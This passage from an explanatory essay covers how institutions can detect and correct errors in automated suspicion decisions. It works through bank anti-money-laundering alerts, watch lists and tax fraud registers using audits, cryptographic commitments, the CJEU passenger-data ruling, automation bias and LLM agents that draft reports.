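| Equally good models that disagree | No, since the person cannot run the models | Yes | No help against a fixed filter; might help against an adaptive system |
| Wrong data | Sometimes, for records the person can see | Often, by checking the original source | Her deposit records are correct |
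| Overlooked facts | Only by guessing which fact matters | Rarely, because the fact is not in the file | The insurance policy would clear her |

A fixed filter for deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 has no rival models, because someone simply chose the numbers. The bank's adaptive system might have rivals that would not have flagged Mercer, perhaps because they grouped her with other convenience stores. But if the bank trained all of them on its analysts' past reports, they could agree with each other and repeat the analysts' mistakes. They would also all lack the information that Mercer's insurance limits her cash. Among customers with deposits like hers and such a limit, perhaps 2% are evading the rule, far below the bank's 20% threshold.

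Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the two sides want the same thing, since a lender gains by lending to someone who will repay. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the sides are adversaries. A launderer would willingly send a bank a forged insurance policy. Overlooked facts are therefore most useful when someone else can confirm them, as Mercer's insurer could in a few minutes.

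### Corrections that need no disclosure

The simplest way to correct errors is to invite people to send whatever they think is relevant. But Mercer doesn't know what the bank suspects, so she might send tax returns and a letter from her landlord that don't address it. The bank can do better by asking about a specific subject without mentioning its suspicion, such as how the business stores its cash and whether its insurer limits the amount.

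American banks may ask customers such questions directly. Where the law is stricter, a bank could hide its suspicions by sending the same questions to, for example, 20 suspected businesses and 180 others picked at random, so that only one recipient in ten is under suspicion. This would take staff time and bother 180 customers, but their answers would improve the bank's records on them. It would not help Khalid, because the accusation against him may concern a conversation that officials cannot mention to anyone.

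Inviting people to contest a decision helps only if the invitation reaches them and somebody reads their replies. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe American states that used algorithms without telling people that a decision had been made or how to appeal. They also cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many found no instructions for appealing, and some complained that nobody ever answered.

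An institution can check identity and input data without any information from the person. DHS TRIP settles about 98% of complaints by matching identities, and a second official who compared Rahinah Ibrahim's nomination form with the agent's intention would have found the mistake in an afternoon. The British tax authority could have tested its border data on a few hundred families before it stopped payments to 23,500. These checks take little work because the error is in a record the institution already holds.

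Re-running a case takes more preparation. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, treat a challenge as a request to check whether the system followed its rules in one case. The institution must have kept the inputs, the relevant circumstances at the time and the version of the software that made the decision. Without these records, it can run the decision again under observation and may still catch some violations. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect the method to work best where the rules are clear and concern the system's own behaviour. "Reason to suspect" is a poor fit, so a re-run could show that the bank's software applied its thresholds properly to Mercer, but not whether the committee was right to file.

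### When suspicion lapses

Re-review and expiry both deal with outdated suspicions. Under re-review, a name stays on the list until someone removes it, whereas under expiry it comes off unless someone renews it.

Suppose a list has 1,000 names, 200 of them wrong. Staff have time to examine 300 names a year, chosen at random, and they judge every name correctly.

| Rule | Wrong names left after a year | Correct names lost |
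|---|---|---|
| Re-review | 140 | None |
| Expiry | None | 560 |

Losing 560 correct names would alarm any security agency, but the loss would be less serious than it looks because staff would examine the most dangerous people first. Staff might also renew names in bulk to avoid blame. Expiry is better suited to lists where wrongly dropping a name does little harm, such as the Dutch tax authority's fraud register, than to the No Fly List. A compromise is to let an entry lapse only if it rests on a single unconfirmed source and no new information has arrived for several years.

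Banks that count suspicious activity reports could let old reports expire, instead of applying a lifetime limit of three. That would help someone whose account looked odd once, after a house sale, but not Mercer, who makes the deposits every week. FinCEN (2025) loosened the official guidance on follow-up, telling banks that they need not do a separate review after filing a report to see whether the activity has continued. A bank that drops these reviews will probably file fewer repeat reports, which would protect customers from rules that count reports, but it will also have one less chance to notice that the first report was a mistake.

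Notice periods and access to money reduce the harm of an error while someone reviews the decision, though they do not correct it by themselves. With 90 days' notice, Mercer could open an account elsewhere before her payments to suppliers bounced. Kyle Horn, who says his bank kept about $50,000 for 18 months, would have been much better off if it had held only the transactions it doubted. Notice also gives a launderer time to move his money, so a bank or the police would need a way to freeze particular sums.

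### A random audit

These corrections don't show how many errors remain. To estimate that number, an auditor with access to the files has to examine decisions chosen at random, including those nobody complained about.

Suppose a regulator picks 400 of the 40,000 accounts that a bank closed in a year and finds that 60 closures were wrong. The estimated error rate is 60 out of 400, or 15%. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is

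$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

which is about 3.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore very likely between 11.5% and 18.5%, or between 4,600 and 7,400 wrongly closed accounts. Halving the margin would take four times as many files. The regulator could publish all these figures without revealing a name, a threshold or the existence of any report.

The arithmetic is reliable only if the auditors can recognise an error, and Mercer's file contains no sign of one. Suppose 20 of the 60 wrong closures were visible in the files and the other 40 could be found only by speaking to the customers. Auditors who read only the files would report an error rate of 5%, with a margin of about two points, and the true rate would be far outside that margin. To find the rest, they would have to contact the customers, as an ombudsman does.

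The auditors would also have to decide beforehand whether closing an innocent customer's account on reasonable suspicion counts as an error. For some customers, even a phone call will not establish whether the money was clean. If the auditors find 60 closures wrong in a sample of 400 and cannot settle another 100, the error rate in the sample is between 15% and 40%. That range is much wider than the sampling margin, and a good report would publish both figures.

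An audit directly corrects only the cases it examines, so several thousand other customers would still be without their accounts. It can help them if the errors share a cause. If 36 of the 60 wrong closures came from the same cash filter, the bank could re-examine every closure that began with that filter, starting with customers who had only one kind of alert. Publishing the error rate would also begin to make it more costly for a bank to drop honest customers, which now costs it almost nothing.

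### Proving that everyone got the same rule

People who hear no reasons may suspect that somebody singled them out. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that publishing the rule would not remove this suspicion, because a person could still doubt whether the institution had applied it in their case. Publishing it would also help tax cheats and terrorists avoid detection. The paper proposes using cryptography to prove that an institution fixed its rule in advance and applied it consistently, a property it calls procedural regularity.

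The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A computer turns a file into a short string of characters and produces a separate opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the string or find a different file and key that fit it. This tool could be applied to an automatic rule for closing accounts.

1. In January the bank makes a commitment to its rule and publishes the string, perhaps in a newspaper, which establishes the date.
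2. When the software decides about a customer, the bank makes two more commitments, one to the customer's data and one to the outcome.
3. The bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed outcome. It reveals none of the three.
4. If a court later orders the bank to disclose the rule and the data, the judge can use the opening keys to check that they match what the bank sealed.

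Mercer could then be confident that the bank had not invented a rule for her. A bank could also prove a property of the rule, such as that it would have given the same result if the customer's gender had been different. The bank would have to keep the rule itself sealed, because a customer who knew that the bank closed accounts after two suspicious activity reports could work out that it had filed two about them.

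The proof has several limits.

- It does not show that the rule is a good one. A bank could prove that it applied a foolish threshold to everybody with perfect consistency.
- It does not show that the data are true. Ibrahim's wrongly marked form would have gone into the envelope with the mistake in it.
- It covers only what a computer decides. Nobody can write a proof about a committee's judgment that a customer seems evasive, and an executive could still order staff to look harder at a client whose politics he dislikes.
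- It does not stop an institution from sealing nonsense or losing the key. An overseer would notice when the time came to open the envelope, and could punish the institution and assume the worst about the missing contents.

Kroll and colleagues accept that their methods can also be inefficient for some uses. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, proofs about machine learning models had been extended only as far as logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a more ambitious system of public audits in which both the records and the rules stay secret and nobody can back-date an entry.

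Even simple commitments could be useful in court. Judge Pillard worried that the Threat Screening Center might not have passed its whole file on Khalid to TSA. If the Center had sealed the file on the day it listed him, a judge could compare that version with the record TSA submitted and see whether anything was missing. The comparison would not reveal evidence that the Center had never put in the file.

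Commitments could also protect a random audit from manipulation. Kroll and colleagues describe random choices that neither side can rig, made by combining a number the institution sealed long before with one it could not foresee. A bank would first seal its full list of closures, and the regulator would then draw a number in public to determine which 400 files to read, so the bank could not steer the auditors towards its best work.

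### A person who checks the machine

European lawmakers rely heavily on human review. From July 2027, for example, banks will have a duty of meaningful human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave the strictest account of what such review requires in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19. The case concerns a 2016 directive under which authorities screen the booking data of air passengers entering or leaving the EU for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Software compares the data with databases and preset criteria. If it finds a match, an officer must review the case before the screening unit passes the name to the police or another authority.

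A Belgian human rights group had challenged the country's law on passenger data. The judges upheld the directive but required authorities to read the powers in it narrowly. They accepted that the software makes a fairly substantial number of mistakes, and set out what the review must look like:

- The criteria must take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones, and the authorities must review them regularly to reduce false positives.
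- Officers need clear and objective standards for deciding whether a match is real, and must keep records of their reviews.
- Where the officer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the officer's result.
- The person need not learn the criteria during the administrative procedure, but must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court.
- The court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. So must the person, except where state security is at risk.

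The judges also held that the directive rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give them, "without human intervention or review", because it might be impossible to tell why such a program had picked someone out. An officer can check each of three named features that a passenger matched, but can do little with only a score of 93 out of 100 except agree or guess. A court that reviews the case later has the same problem.

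This part of the ruling depends partly on the directive's use of the term "pre-determined" criteria, so it does not ban machine learning in banks. Its scope is also debatable for passenger screening. A model that engineers train, freeze and test before use does not change itself, so it may fall outside the ban, though its score may be just as hard to explain. The ruling's reasoning about opacity would still be an argument against using it.

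The requirement to consider exonerating circumstances might have helped Mercer. A cash filter built on it would check whether the customer has an ordinary reason for keeping deposits small, and the bank would need to have collected that information.

Reviewers can also follow every instruction and still fail because they defer to the computer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a simulated flight experiment in the 1990s, people with a very reliable computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its bad advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Bank analysts do not obviously behave like this now, since they dismiss most of their alerts, but their software is usually wrong, which makes it easy to be sceptical. If better models made nine alerts out of ten correct, analysts would soon learn that agreeing is nearly always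 right, and the innocent tenth customer might get less attention than Mercer did.

A bank could measure how well its analysts recognize false alarms by slipping cases with a known innocent explanation into their queue and counting how many they clear. The test would reveal nothing to customers.

### AI agents on the alert desk

AI agents are beginning to do the analysts' work. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes agents that plan an inquiry, identify the likely type of crime, search outside sources and draft the suspicious activity report. Another agent checks the draft as it develops, and human investigators revise the result. The stated benefits are cheaper drafting and reports that fit regulators' expectations better. Neither would have helped Mercer, and the checking agent might not have noticed the mistake if it had read the same bank records as the drafting agent.

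Two other designs come closer to what she needed. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) presents an agent for customer checks that runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. Its instructions tell it to take specific facts only from the bank's database, cite them, avoid speculation and point out missing information. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that recommends what to do with an alert, while people remain responsible for the decision. The model cites its evidence, states its uncertainty and identifies what would change its recommendation, including which missing piece of corroboration would matter most.

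The last feature is a counterfactual explanation given to the analyst instead of the customer. A list of changes that would lower the risk could help a launderer escape detection, but an analyst can safely see it and turn it into a question. For Mercer it might read "no information on why deposits stay below $10,000; an insurance or storage limit would lower the risk". The analyst could then ring her to ask how she stores her cash, and she would supply the missing information without learning that she was under suspicion.

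This depends on someone asking the customer for the missing information. A bank could instead use the agent to close alerts faster and just note the missing information in the file. The papers describe what the systems produce for analysts, but the evidence that would matter to customers is how often a flagged gap leads to a question and how often the answer clears the customer. Agents make both easy to count because every search and draft can be logged.

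### The alerts that leave no record

Those logs have mattered more since the October 2025 guidance, in which FinCEN and the bank regulators also told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN had encouraged this documentation since 2006 but never required it. A bank that still wants a record can usually write a short statement.

The change may help innocent customers, because making it easier to clear them should reduce defensive reports. If clearing someone takes a page of justification, a tired analyst has a reason to file a report instead. A Treasury official acknowledged the industry's complaint that the paperwork had become increasingly onerous.

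If a bank keeps notes only on the customers it reports, however, an auditor can look for innocent people among them but cannot see why the bank cleared similar customers. The test for political bias in account closures has the same weakness, since it compares customers who set off the same alert. Without notes on the customers it clears, a bank could clear its friends and report people it dislikes. It could show a good reason for every report, and nobody could check the clearances. When a cleared customer sets off another alert, the analyst also has to start again.

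The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks, in its Mondaq article, that many banks may keep documenting some of these decisions anyway, because a note written at the time is useful if a regulator later challenges the choice. Regulators could ask for a very short note. In Mercer's case, "cash insurance limit, policy seen" would have been enough, and the next analyst would have known not to raise the same question.
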